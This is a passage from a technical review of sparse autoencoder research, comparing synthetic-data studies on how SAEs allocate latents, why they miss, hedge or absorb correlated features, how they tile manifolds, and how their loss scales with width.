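Song and colleagues instead found that a cluster's share of the latents was roughly proportional to its probability raised to the power 1.4. By that rule, the first cluster gets about 38 latents, the second about 14 and the tenth one or two. The SAE favours common features and recovers them more accurately, but it starts learning features from rarer clusters long before it has learned all those in the first.

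The result doesn't fit the theory of feature manifolds either. If each cluster behaved like one manifold, its share of latents would be proportional to its probability raised to the power 1/(1+β), an exponent below 1 for any positive β. The observed allocation is more concentrated than this theory predicts and less concentrated than the discrete theory predicts, possibly because feature directions overlap. Once an SAE has several dozen latents for the first cluster, they can partly reconstruct its remaining features, so the next latent may reduce the loss more elsewhere. The count also includes poor matches, because Song and colleagues match every latent to some planted feature.

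Frequency also affects whether two SAEs agree. In a larger simulation, Song and colleagues gave the clusters a long tail of extremely rare features and trained TopK SAEs with 1,000 latents from different random starting points. Latents that fired often had close counterparts in the other SAE, while those that fired rarely often did not. (The text gives the number of planted features as 400,000, and a figure caption gives it as 5,000.)

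### Where the failures come from

An SAE might miss a feature for at least four reasons: the training data may contain too few examples of it, the encoder may be unable to detect it, training may get stuck at a poor solution, or the solution with the lowest loss may leave it out.

*Beyond SAEs* largely rules out too little data as an explanation for the results of its own sweep. With 12,288 equally frequent features, each one appears in about 4,900 of the million training samples. ConSDL recovered nearly all of them in five passes, the same number as the SAEs, so the samples contained enough information. Even at s = 1, where the rarest feature appears about 490 times, ConSDL's average cosine was 0.92. However, the TopK SAEs might have done better with longer training. Peng and colleagues trained theirs on about 200 times as many samples.

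In *Sanity Checks*, a shortage of data can't explain the failures on equally frequent features, because the TopK SAE recovered those features from the same dataset. A shortage could explain some of the missing features in the other version, because the rarest appear about three times in a million samples and the description of the experiment doesn't give the number of training samples.

To measure the encoder's error separately, *Beyond SAEs* freezes a trained SAE's directions and replaces its encoder's output with the result of a search for the best sparse combination of those directions. With 3,072 equally frequent features, the ReLU and TopK SAEs had learned almost perfect directions, but their encoders combined them poorly. The search raised the variance explained from 66% to 89% for the ReLU SAE and from 81% to 92% for the TopK SAE. For the ReLU SAE, it also raised the average correlation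 between the latents' values and the features' true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98.

On 12,288 features, the same procedure raised the TopK SAE's explained variance only from 40% to 42%, and the correlation stayed at 0.02. Improving the encoder after training can't fix an SAE whose directions are wrong. A better encoder might help during training, because training adjusts the SAE's directions according to which latents the encoder activates.

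The success of ConSDL supports this idea but doesn't prove it. ConSDL also corrects the values of the chosen latents and penalises latents that fire together while pointing in similar directions, and the paper tests removing these additions only on activations from real models. A more careful encoder is also not enough by itself. MP-SAE, which chooses latents one at a time to explain what remains of the sample, averaged 0.99 on 6,144 equally frequent features but only 0.25 at s = 0.7.

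Song and colleagues argue that TopK SAEs should converge on the same features, because a dictionary is essentially unique if it reconstructs sufficiently varied data perfectly and the encoder returns the exact strengths for every combination of k features. But when two or more features are active, a linear encoder can return exact strengths only if each latent's weights are orthogonal to the directions of all the other features. This is impossible under superposition, where there are more features than dimensions, so no standard SAE can meet the argument's conditions there, although it may come close on typical samples.

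Of the possible causes, training and the loss itself are the hardest to separate. In the experiments where the SAE has a latent for each planted feature, those features would give a perfect reconstruction if the encoder could find the best sparse combination for every sample. With a linear encoder, they might do no better than other directions. In *Sanity Checks*, the estimated score for the true directions with a simple encoder is about the same as the 67% that the three failing SAEs reached without finding those directions. These SAEs may have got stuck in training, or they may have found solutions with an equally low loss. Starting an SAE from the planted directions would help distinguish these cases, since it would stay there only if moving away didn't lower the loss.

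TopK's success on the same data shows at least that gradient descent can find the planted directions. *Sanity Checks* attributes this success to TopK's strict limit on every sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions than a limit on the average. This is plausible, but no experiment in the study isolates the effect.

### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict most for BatchTopK. In *Sanity Checks*, it recovered only 3 of 3,200 equally frequent features, but in *Beyond SAEs*, its average cosine on 3,072 equally frequent features was 0.98, the same as for TopK. Both studies drew feature strengths from the same distribution. The main known differences in their data are the number of dimensions (100 and 768, respectively) and the number of active features (20 and 60).

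More dimensions reduce the overlap between random directions, while more active features add interference. The table shows the estimated net effect for an encoder that projects each activation onto the true directions and keeps as many latents as there are active features. "Correct picks" is the share of the kept latents whose feature is present.

| Study | Dimensions | Features | Active | Correct picks | Recovery |
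|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues | 256 | 512 | 5 | 77% | nearly all (ReLU) |
| Peng and colleagues | 512 | 4,096 | 8 | 76% | far beyond the guarantee (TopK) |
| *Beyond SAEs*, smallest | 768 | 3,072 | 60 | 75% | average cosine 0.98 (TopK, BatchTopK) |
| *Beyond SAEs*, largest | 768 | 12,288 | 60 | 65% | average cosine 0.18 (TopK) |
| *Sanity Checks* | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 34% | 99.9% (TopK), 0.1% (BatchTopK) |

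In the first three rows, about three in four picks are correct, and SAEs generally do well. In the last row, only one in three picks is correct, and every SAE type except TopK fails. Interference is therefore a good explanation for the conflict over BatchTopK.

It doesn't explain the results for TopK, which failed on the largest dictionary in *Beyond SAEs* but succeeded under much heavier interference in *Sanity Checks*. The most likely causes are the number of features and the length of training. The larger dictionary has almost four times as many features to learn, and its SAE trained for only about 39,000 steps, while Peng and colleagues trained for about a million. Repeating the failed run with more steps would be an easy way to test whether short training caused the failure.

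Differences in scoring matter less, except in very small models. Peng and colleagues require a cosine of 0.9 and *Sanity Checks* requires 0.8, but a BatchTopK SAE that recovers 3 features at the lower threshold could not recover more at the higher one. Averages such as MCC can mislead more. In their smallest experiment, Song and colleagues planted 16 features in 8 dimensions and reported an MCC of 0.97 for a TopK SAE and 0.63 for a ReLU SAE. In 8 dimensions, 16 random directions would score about 0.6, so the ReLU SAE had learned almost nothing that MCC could detect.

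These results make it risky to rank types of SAE by a single synthetic test. The difference between TopK and BatchTopK grows from almost nothing when interference is mild to as large as possible when it is severe. *Sanity Checks* treats TopK's success on synthetic data as an artifact of that data's simplicity, because TopK had no comparable advantage over randomised baselines on activations from Gemma 2 2B.

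## What happens when features are correlated or nested?

When features tend to occur together, an SAE can lower its loss by mixing several of them in one latent. The allocation theory rules this out by assuming that a latent for one feature can't affect the error on another. But if dogs appear only in texts about pets, a latent that fires on pets also carries information about dogs. Adding a little of the dog direction to that latent reduces the average error on dogs but slightly increases the error when the pet is a cat.

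SAEs fail in two main ways when features are correlated or nested. In feature hedging, the SAE has a latent for only one of two correlated features and mixes some of the other into that latent. In absorption, both features have latents, but the latent for the narrower feature also represents part of the broader one, which the broader feature's own latent should represent.

### Hedging with one latent and two features

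Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, study the smallest possible case, an SAE with a single latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1. Call the features "pet" and "dog". In one of their settings, pet occurs alone in 30% of samples and together with dog in 10%, and dog never occurs alone. The encoder and decoder share one direction of length 1, tilted from pet towards dog by an angle θ. The SAE reconstructs each activation by projecting it onto this direction, so the average squared error is

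0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

A latent that points exactly at pet (θ = 0) has an error of 0.1, all from failing to reconstruct dog. This equals the loss R(1) that the discrete theory predicts. But the error is lowest at tan 2θ = 2/3, or about 17°, where it is 0.070, or 30% lower. The latent at this angle has a cosine of 0.96 with pet and 0.29 with dog. If pet instead occurs alone in 10% of samples and with dog in 30%, tilting the latent 40° toward dog cuts the error from 0.3 to 0.046.

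Adding a sparsity penalty barely moves the minimum, because the tilted latent fires on exactly the same samples as before. Trained SAEs behave as the calculation predicts. When pet was present in 25% of samples and dog in a fifth of those, the trained latent's cosine with dog was about a quarter of its cosine with pet, close to the ratio of 0.24 given by the same formula.

Nesting is not necessary for hedging. The other experiments in *Feature Hedging* keep the single latent and change how the second feature depends on the first:

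- If the two are independent, the latent learns the first feature cleanly. The SAE's constant offset picks up the second, at a strength equal to its frequency.
- If the second is present in 20% of samples with the first and 10% of samples without it, the latent mixes the two when the sparsity penalty is weak. A penalty 100 times stronger prevents this, because the mixed latent would also fire on some samples that contain only the second feature.
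- If these percentages are swapped, the latent takes on a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty doesn't help.

With two latents, the SAE recovered both features in both correlated cases, even under the weak penalty. So in these toy experiments, correlation interfered with recovery only when the SAE was too narrow.

Language model SAEs are presumably always too narrow in this sense. To estimate hedging, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions compared with random directions. They tested widths from 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below but still detectable at the largest width.

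### When L0 is wrong

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of samples, so two were active on average. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started another SAE at the true directions but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away from those directions. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature. This component was negative when the correlation was −0.4 and disappeared when there was no correlation.

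A larger test used 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. The SAE learned the true features at an L0 of 11 and many of them at 18, but at 5 every latent was a mixture of features. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that used the true directions at the same L0. Some of this gap may come from constant offsets, which the true-direction SAE lacked, but choosing the SAE with the lower error at this L0 would still mean choosing the one with mixed latents.

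How training reaches the final L0 also matters. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 recovered the features, while those that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many incorrect latents, apparently because they were stuck in a local minimum.

*Sparse but Wrong* proves that the true directions are not a local minimum of the squared error if some samples have more active features than the SAE is allowed to use. The proof covers SAEs without offsets and predicts a positive mixture whatever the correlation. In the experiments, however, the sign of the mixture followed the sign of the correlation. The offset in the trained SAEs probably explains the difference. It can supply the average contribution of the missing features, which leaves only the correlated part for the latents to pick up.

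The two problems also combine. With 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most frequent features active at once. Even at that L0, the latents contained some of the rarer features. So a scaling experiment that widens the SAE while holding k fixed changes both how many features the latents could represent and how badly they mix them.

### Absorption with a latent for each feature

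In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. One feature was present in 25% of samples and the other three in 5% each, always with strength 1. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one rare feature occur only with the common one, keeping its overall rate at 5%.

Call the common feature pet and the nested one dog again. The SAE learned the following:

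| Latent | Fires when | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| First | pet is present without dog | pet |
| Second | dog is present | pet + dog |

The reconstruction is still perfect, but a sample with a dog now activates one latent instead of two. If latent directions have length 1, the sparsity penalty on that sample falls from 2λ to 1.41λ. The pet latent looks like a pet detector but doesn't activate on dogs, which make up a fifth of all pets.

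This SAE scores worse than it should on the recovery measures used on synthetic data. The second latent detects dogs perfectly, but its cosine similarity is 0.71 with both pet and dog, so it fails a threshold of 0.8 for either. The first latent has exactly the same direction as pet, but its F1 is 0.89.

Absorption adds no reconstruction error here because the strengths never vary. If the strengths of parent and child vary independently between 0 and 1, as in the nested simulations of Peng and colleagues, a single latent for both leaves an average squared error of about 0.08 when they occur together. Their SAEs were also allowed as many active latents as there were active features, so absorption had little benefit. That may be why their results with nested features were so much better.

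A strict limit on L0 can have the same effect as a penalty. In a worked example from *Sparse but Wrong*, the first feature occurs alone in 40% of samples and with the second in another 40%, and only one of the SAE's two latents can fire at a time. The true directions give an error of 0.4. Keeping one latent on the second feature and tilting the other toward it reduces the error to about 0.15. The example doesn't cover an absorbing SAE, which would have one latent for the first feature and one for the sum of both, and an error of zero.

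In a Gemma 2 2B SAE, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a latent that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent is only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of the word. They found this pattern, called feature absorption, in every language model SAE they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones.

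Hedging and absorption therefore respond to width in opposite ways:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | squared error | sparsity |
| Features involved | any correlated features | a parent and its child |
| Features with a latent | one of them | both |
| Encoder and decoder | mix features in the same way | disagree |
| Effect of a wider SAE | improves | worsens |

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their first few latents must reconstruct the activations on their own, as in a very narrow SAE. In a toy model with one parent feature and three equally common child features, *Feature Hedging* found that giving the inner reconstruction loss a quarter of the weight of the full one made absorption and hedging nearly cancel. When the children occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's appearances, no single weight worked for all three.

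Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for something else, a shared parent latent that replaces the latents for its children. Suppose each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a perpendicular part of length δ, and k children are active together. Representing each child takes k latents and leaves no error. Using the parent alone takes one latent and leaves a squared error of kδ². If each active latent costs λ, the parent alone is cheaper when

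λ > δ² k / (k − 1)

For δ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two active children and 0.33 with four. Comparing the two options numerically in 30 settings gave results close to the formula, though this only checks the algebra. In 12 of 16 settings, trained TopK SAEs switched within one active latent of the predicted point. If only one child can be active at a time, as in SynthSAEBench, the parent alone is never the better option.

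### Results on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on SynthSAEBench, each with 4,096 latents and 200 million training samples. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and trained five SAEs from different random seeds at each value.

Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, with the highest MCC and the highest F1, which peaked at about 0.88, but their explained variance was poor. Their scores dropped at low L0, apparently because many latents had almost stopped firing. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit what remains of the activation, had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were in between and nearly tied. The comparison leaves out plain TopK SAEs, which recovered features best on the 100-dimensional synthetic data of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

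To see how detectable the features are, they trained a logistic regression probe on the true labels for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes had a mean F1 of 0.974. This isn't exactly comparable to the SAE's 0.88, because an SAE's score covers whichever features its latents happen to match. But a probe computes a weighted sum and applies a cutoff, as an SAE's encoder does for each latent. A linear encoder could therefore detect these features almost perfectly, so the SAE's shortfall must come mainly from its training objective or from how well training optimizes it.

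Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point to several patterns that also occur in language model SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs do well on benchmarks of latent quality despite poor reconstruction, while matching-pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on those benchmarks. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well. SAEs perform worse than supervised probes. Raising L0 improves recall but lowers precision.

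They then changed one property of the data at a time. The SAEs had an L0 of 25, except when the firing probabilities changed, in which case L0 changed in proportion.

| Property | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 256 to 1,536 | More overlap lowers explained variance, except for matching pursuit, where it rises while MCC and F1 fall |
| Correlation scale | 0 to 0.25 | Stronger correlation raises explained variance, except for Matryoshka, and slightly lowers F1; MCC is mixed |
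| Correlation rank | 1 to 100 | Almost no effect |
| Firing probabilities | all multiplied by a common factor | Same ranking of SAE types |
| Standard deviation of strengths | 0.5 to 10 | More spread raises MCC but lowers F1 and explained variance |
| Hierarchy | two children per parent, six levels below the root | Same ranking of SAE types |

The matching-pursuit result is a reason to be cautious about explained variance. With more overlap, some latent is more likely to point roughly towards what remains of the activation, whether or not its feature is present. The best of 4,096 random directions captures about 5% of a vector's squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. A method that searches for the best-fitting latent at every step can therefore increase explained variance without learning any features.

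The correlation results are weaker evidence than the ranges suggest. According to the paper, the generator shrinks all its shared factors if they would account for more than 99% of any feature's score. With 25 factors and 16,384 features, this should happen once the scale passes about 0.125. Larger settings would then change nothing, and the typical correlation between two scores would never exceed about 0.08, compared with 0.4 in the toy model in *Sparse but Wrong*. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain the null result for rank by saying that rank changes the pattern of correlations but not their strength. By their own formula, however, the typical correlation rises from about 0.006 at rank 1 to 0.056 at rank 100, so the result shows that correlations this small have little effect.

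F1 falls when strengths vary more, partly because of how the benchmark generates them. Strengths have means between 4 and 5, and the generator sets negative draws to zero, so with a standard deviation of 10, about a third of all firings would have zero strength. If the benchmark still counts these as firings, as its definition of F1 implies, even a perfect detector would miss them. Surprisingly, ordinary SAEs with the classic penalty had the best MCC when strengths varied most, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why.

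None of these tests removes nesting completely, so they can't show how much of the shortfall it causes. They do suggest that nesting matters more than the random correlations, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect.

### Lower loss without more features

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* assumes that SAEs with 4,096 latents learn roughly the first 4,096 features of SynthSAEBench, as the discrete theory predicts. The top three levels of the feature trees contain 2,688 features, which leaves latents for only 1,408 of the 8,192 features at the lowest level. Of the 2,048 parents just above that level, 1,696 would have a latent while none of their four children did, which is the situation that produces hedging.

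A rough calculation shows how much an SAE could gain by mixing child features into a parent's latent. Suppose a parent always occurs with exactly one of four equally common, equally strong children. A latent that fires whenever the parent is present gives the best reconstruction if it adds a quarter of each child's direction to the parent's. This removes a quarter of the squared error on the children, even though the SAE has not learned any of them individually. It also reduces the latent's cosine with the parent from 1 to 0.89.

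The loss can therefore fall below R(N), the total frequency of the features left out, without the discovery count increasing. Someone who inferred the count from the loss would conclude that the SAE had found features it had only averaged into others. Absorption is even harder to see, because a latent can stop detecting its feature correctly without changing the squared error.

Mixing changes the exponent only if the fraction it removes of the error from missing features varies with width. If that fraction were constant, the loss curve would shift down but keep its slope. Evidence from Gemma 2 2B suggests that hedging weakens as SAEs widen, which would flatten the curve. For example, if mixing removed 30% of that error at 256 latents and 10% at 4,096, the fitted exponent would be 0.09 too low.

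The correlation test on SynthSAEBench also suggests mixing, since explained variance rose while F1 fell slightly. This evidence isn't conclusive, because correlation also concentrates the data's variance in fewer directions, which makes the data easier to reconstruct. MCC also didn't fall consistently, as it should have if mixing were the whole explanation.

Measuring the effect on the exponent would require varying the width, which few of these experiments do. *Feature Hedging* compares one latent with two in its toy models and covers a wide range of widths only on language models, where the true features are unknown. *Sparse but Wrong* uses 50 and 25 latents on the same 50 features. The toy model of absorption always has four latents, and the evidence that absorption grows with width comes from language model SAEs. The SynthSAEBench experiments vary the data and L0 but always use 4,096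 latents. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses both 4,096 and 16,384 latents on a variant of the benchmark, but two widths are too few to establish a scaling law.

SynthSAEBench uses SAEs with 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 features, so they can't be expected to represent all the features cleanly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the mismatch is deliberate, to match the situation in language models. They regard imperfect recovery as the problem to solve, and want methods that learn some features cleanly even when there isn't room for all of them. That is a good reason to keep the SAEs narrow, but it is weaker support for their further conclusion that the bottleneck lies in SAE architectures and training dynamics. When an SAE is too narrow, mixed latents can have a lower squared error than correct ones, so better training on the same loss could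 make recovery worse.

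## What happens when features are curves and surfaces?

A feature such as the day of the week may take values around a loop in activation space instead of along a single direction. An SAE can represent the loop in two ways. It can learn a basis, which is a few latents whose directions span the plane containing the loop and whose values vary together as the day changes. It can also tile the loop, so that each latent fires on one short arc. A basis has a fixed size, but tiling can use more latents as the SAE gets wider. Whether curves and surfaces leave too few latents for rare features therefore depends on which representation the SAE learns.

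### Tiling a circle

Michaud and colleagues first trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle of radius 1 in two dimensions. Four latents are enough to reconstruct every point. Each axis needs two, one for each direction, because a latent can't take negative values. More latents barely improve the reconstruction, but they can reduce the sparsity penalty. A point halfway between two axes needs a value of 0.71 on each of two latents, which gives a sparsity penalty of 1.41λ. A single latent pointing at it would need a value of 1, which gives a penalty of only λ.

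The size of the saving follows from simple geometry. If n latents are evenly spaced and each point uses the two nearest, the values needed for exact reconstruction add up on average to

tan(π/n) / (π/n)

This is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24. With λ = 0.1 and the best possible latent values, the corresponding total losses are about 0.122, 0.103 and 0.098. Adding latents cannot bring the loss below 0.0975. The trained SAEs behaved similarly. They divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until the circle held dozens of latents.

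Almost all of this gain comes from the penalty, since the squared error is only about 0.005 even with four latents. The circle example therefore shows that the classic penalty rewards tiling, but it doesn't explain why squared error alone follows a power law in TopK SAEs, which have no penalty.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that the same incentive exists in higher dimensions. It considers points on a sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace, and latents that already form a perpendicular basis for that subspace. If λ is below t/√d and every point is encoded with the best latent values, adding one more latent can still lower the loss. The penalty shrinks each latent's value, which leaves a small error along every axis. These errors add up along the diagonal, where a new latent reduces the error by more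 than its own penalty.

### Hollow spheres

In their main experiments, Michaud and colleagues trained each SAE for 12,000 steps on batches of 2,048 points, with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1. The penalty multiplied each latent's value by the length of its direction, so using small values with long directions wouldn't reduce it.

For higher-dimensional hollow spheres, the loss kept falling until at least 10,000 latents had been added. For dimensions 6 to 8, the measured β between 100 and 10,000 latents was about 0.05. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in latents lowers the loss by only about a fifth. A β this small is likely to be below α, which is the dangerous case in the allocation theory.

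The loss can't keep falling at the measured slope forever, because it includes the penalty. On a sphere in eight dimensions, a basis of 16 latents has a loss of about 0.21, and the lower limit is again 0.0975. If the loss fell from 0.21 with an exponent of 0.05, it would reach the limit at about 100 million latents, so the curve has to flatten before that width. 100 million is also the largest width in the simulation where nearly all the latents went to one manifold.

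What matters for allocation is how much the next latent gains, not the total loss. Covering a sphere with latents spaced an angle δ apart takes a number of latents proportional to δ^(−(d−1)), and the avoidable part of the penalty falls as δ². With ideal latent values, the reducible loss should therefore eventually fall as

n^(−2/(d−1))

or n^(−0.29) in eight dimensions. Using 0.05 as β probably exaggerates how many latents a very wide SAE would spend on such a sphere. But 0.29 is still below the α of 0.5 in the simulation, so a hollow sphere would remain a problem, only a milder one.

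### Why varying strength favours a basis

The result changes when the points also vary in their distance from the centre. Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment on thick shells, with radii between 0.5 and 2, and the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. The loss of JumpReLU SAEs, trained with a different sparsity penalty, levelled off at about the same point. A basis with one latent for the positive direction and one for the negative direction of each dimension has two latents per dimension.

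The shape of the region where a latent fires helps explain this. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, point out that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. On a circle of radius 1, a boundary 0.94 from the centre cuts off an arc extending 20° to either side of the latent's direction. At radius 2, the same latent fires up to 62° away, and at radius 0.9 it never fires. No threshold gives it a narrow arc at every radius. A basis latent has a threshold of zero, so it fires for the same directions at every radius, and its value grows in proportion to the feature's strength.

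Tiling thus fails on shells because of the encoder. If the SAE could choose the best latent values, tiling would still lower the loss, because Dalili and Mahdavi's argument would apply at each radius separately. A method that kept the classic penalty but searched for the best latent values could therefore start tiling again, even though better encoders improve recovery in other synthetic tests.

In the allocation theory, a d-dimensional feature whose loss levels off after 2d latents is like a discrete feature that takes up 2d latents instead of one. If every feature had four dimensions, an SAE with N latents would discover about N/8 features, and the loss would still fall as N^(−α). Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument against pathological scaling, since earlier work found variation in strength in the manifolds of real language models.

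They also mention a case they did not test, a low-dimensional manifold that ripples through many dimensions. A basis has to cover every dimension the manifold passes through, whereas the number of tiles depends on the manifold's length or area. A long, winding curve could therefore require a basis with many directions.

The other gap concerns TopK SAEs. According to Hindupur and colleagues, TopK latents fire on angular regions, because only the k highest-scoring latents can fire. If the encoder has no constant offsets, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so variation in a feature's strength doesn't stop a TopK SAE from tiling it. But a TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty for tiling to reduce, so a basis is already ideal as long as k is large enough.

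### When too few latents can fire

If k is smaller than the number of dimensions a feature spans, a basis won't work, because reconstructing most points takes more latents than may fire. Dalili and Mahdavi calculate how many latents an SAE then needs. Suppose a feature has strength t and its values fill at least a patch of the sphere in its d-dimensional subspace. To reconstruct every value to within a distance ε using at most k latents at a time, where k is less than d, the number of latents must be at least

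C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

The constant C depends on d, k and the size of the patch. The table gives an example for a feature with eight dimensions.

| Latents that may fire at once | Growth in the bound when the error must halve | Fastest possible exponent for squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 times | 0.29 |
| 2 | 8 times | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 times | 2 |
| 8 | none: a basis is exact | none |

The last column is found by inverting the bound and applies to the worst-reconstructed point, not the average. It shows how tiling could produce a power law in squared error without any sparsity penalty. The bound also holds, with a looser error, when other features and noise are present.

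The reassuring result on shells may therefore not hold for TopK SAEs. The ReLU SAEs could use any number of latents, as long as the reduction in error outweighed the sparsity penalty. A TopK SAE has to divide its k active latents among all the features in an activation, so if several of those features span many dimensions, it may have to tile them even when their strengths vary.

### Many manifolds at once

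Michaud and colleagues only simulated the competition between manifolds and rare features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on mixtures of manifolds. They planted 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, with six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. To make each sample, they summed points from four randomly chosen manifolds. They scaled every manifold to the same average size so that none would dominate the loss.

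They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million samples, with k between 3 and 25, and observed three regimes:

- At low k, the SAE shatters a manifold, using nearly separate sets of latents for different regions of it.
- At intermediate k, it captures the manifold with a small group of latents that together span the manifold's subspace.
- At high k, the representation is diluted. Many redundant latents fire on each point, and no small group accounts for the manifold.

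To measure capture, they chose the latents whose directions best matched a manifold and calculated how much of its contribution those latents reconstructed. When they chose as many latents as the manifold's subspace has dimensions, the score peaked near k = 4. This is surprising, because four manifolds span 10 or 11 dimensions on average, and four active latents can't reconstruct that many exactly. Another analysis, based on which latents fire together, distinguished the manifolds most cleanly at k between about 8 and 16, which fits the number of dimensions better.

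The score also uses a strict definition of capture. Two latents with non-negative values can represent only points in the sector between their directions, so a full circle takes at least three. An SAE with a perfect basis of positive and negative latents would score poorly if the score counted only two of them. Bhalla and colleagues partly address this by also reporting scores for up to two additional latents.

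The experiment shows that real SAEs can tile manifolds when several are present, and that k affects how they do it. It doesn't test whether tiling keeps an SAE from learning rare features, because every manifold appears in one sample in 12 and there are no rare features. The 48 manifolds together span about 126 dimensions, so a full basis with two latents per dimension would need about 252 of the 512 latents. That leaves about 260 latents with no other features to represent. All the SAEs had the same width, so the results can't be used to estimate an exponent for the loss or a curve for the discovery count.

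### One curved manifold for a whole layer

Zaher and colleagues, who treat a layer's activations as one curved manifold instead of a sum of features, tested how its dimension and curvature affect SAE scaling. Each of their 150 synthetic manifolds consists of the points

x(z) = Uz + (a/√m) Σ_j v_j cos(ω w_j·z + φ_j)

where the sum runs over m = 256 terms and z is a list of d numbers, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The matrix U places z in a flat d-dimensional subspace of a 128-dimensional space. The second term bends this flat sheet in random directions v_j. The w_j and φ_j are random too, ω is 1, and the amplitude a controls how strongly the sheet bends.

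The dimension d ranged from 4 to 16. The amplitude was zero for 13 flat controls and otherwise varied from about 0.3 to 5, independently of d. For each manifold, they trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 at five widths from 256 to 4,096 latents. They fitted a straight line to the five losses on logarithmic axes to get a scaling rate. They used the error at 4,096 latents as a stand-in for the loss floor.

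The regressions leave out manifolds with six or fewer dimensions. Close to any point, a curved manifold is nearly flat and runs along d tangent directions. Its bending adds up to d(d+1)/2 more directions, one for each pair of coordinates and one for each coordinate with itself. For d = 6 this makes 27 directions in total, which 32 active latents can span, so the main effect of curvature need not cause any error. For d = 7 the total is 35, which is too many. This left 113 curved manifolds, with the following shares of variance explained:

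| Predictor | Scaling rate | Error at 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension alone | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Curvature alone | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The SAEs reconstructed the flat controls almost perfectly, with a relative error below 0.00002. This agrees with the basis argument, because these manifolds have at most 16 dimensions and 32 latents may fire.

A simple tiling argument suggests why dimension controls the rate. If flat patches of size δ cover the manifold, each deviates from the surface by a distance proportional to δ², so the squared error is proportional to δ⁴. The number of patches, n, grows as δ^(−d), so the error is proportional to n^(−4/d). The exponent would be 0.57 for d = 7 and 0.25 for d = 16. Brill derives the same form for ReLU networks in general. The argument is only a rough guide here, because 32 latents can combine into far more patches than there are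 latents. Zaher and colleagues explain the slow scaling on Gaussian noise in a similar way, since the noise fills every dimension of the space even though it isn't curved.

The evidence that curvature creates a floor is weaker. The fits of the rate did not include a floor, so if strongly curved manifolds had large floors, their fitted slopes should have been noticeably shallower. Yet curvature alone explains only 9% of the variation in slope. Curvature seems more likely to multiply the whole loss, which would raise the error at 4,096 latents without changing the slope. The generator makes this likely because, for d = 10, the bending term accounts for about 1% of the variance at the smallest amplitude and almost 80% at the largest, and the rest lies in a flat subspace that the SAE can reconstruct exactly.

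A permanent floor on the error is also hard to justify in theory. In an abstract for the machine learning conference ICML, Zaher and colleagues describe an irreducible error in any sparse linear approximation of a curved manifold. In the main text of the full paper, they claim only that extra width reduces the error slowly over the widths one can train, which is easier to defend. In an appendix, they still argue that curvature leaves some error even when latents become dense on the manifold. But the patch each latent covers shrinks as latents get denser, and the error from curvature shrinks with it. With enough latents, any given activation will have one that points almost exactly at it. Any permanent floor would have to come from the encoder or from training.

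### Geometry and scaling in Gemma 2

The synthetic experiment supplements the main study by Zaher and colleagues, who examined 844 public JumpReLU SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection, covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. At each layer they fitted

ln L = a + b ln n + c ln k + g (ln n)(ln k)

where n is the width and k is the measured L0. The exponent for width is then −(b + g ln k), which they evaluate at k = 50. Most layers have SAEs at only two widths, 16,000 and either 65,000 or 128,000, so the exponent is essentially the slope between two points. Near five-sixths of the way through each network, where OpenAI measured 0.18 for GPT-4, it comes within about 0.03 of that value.

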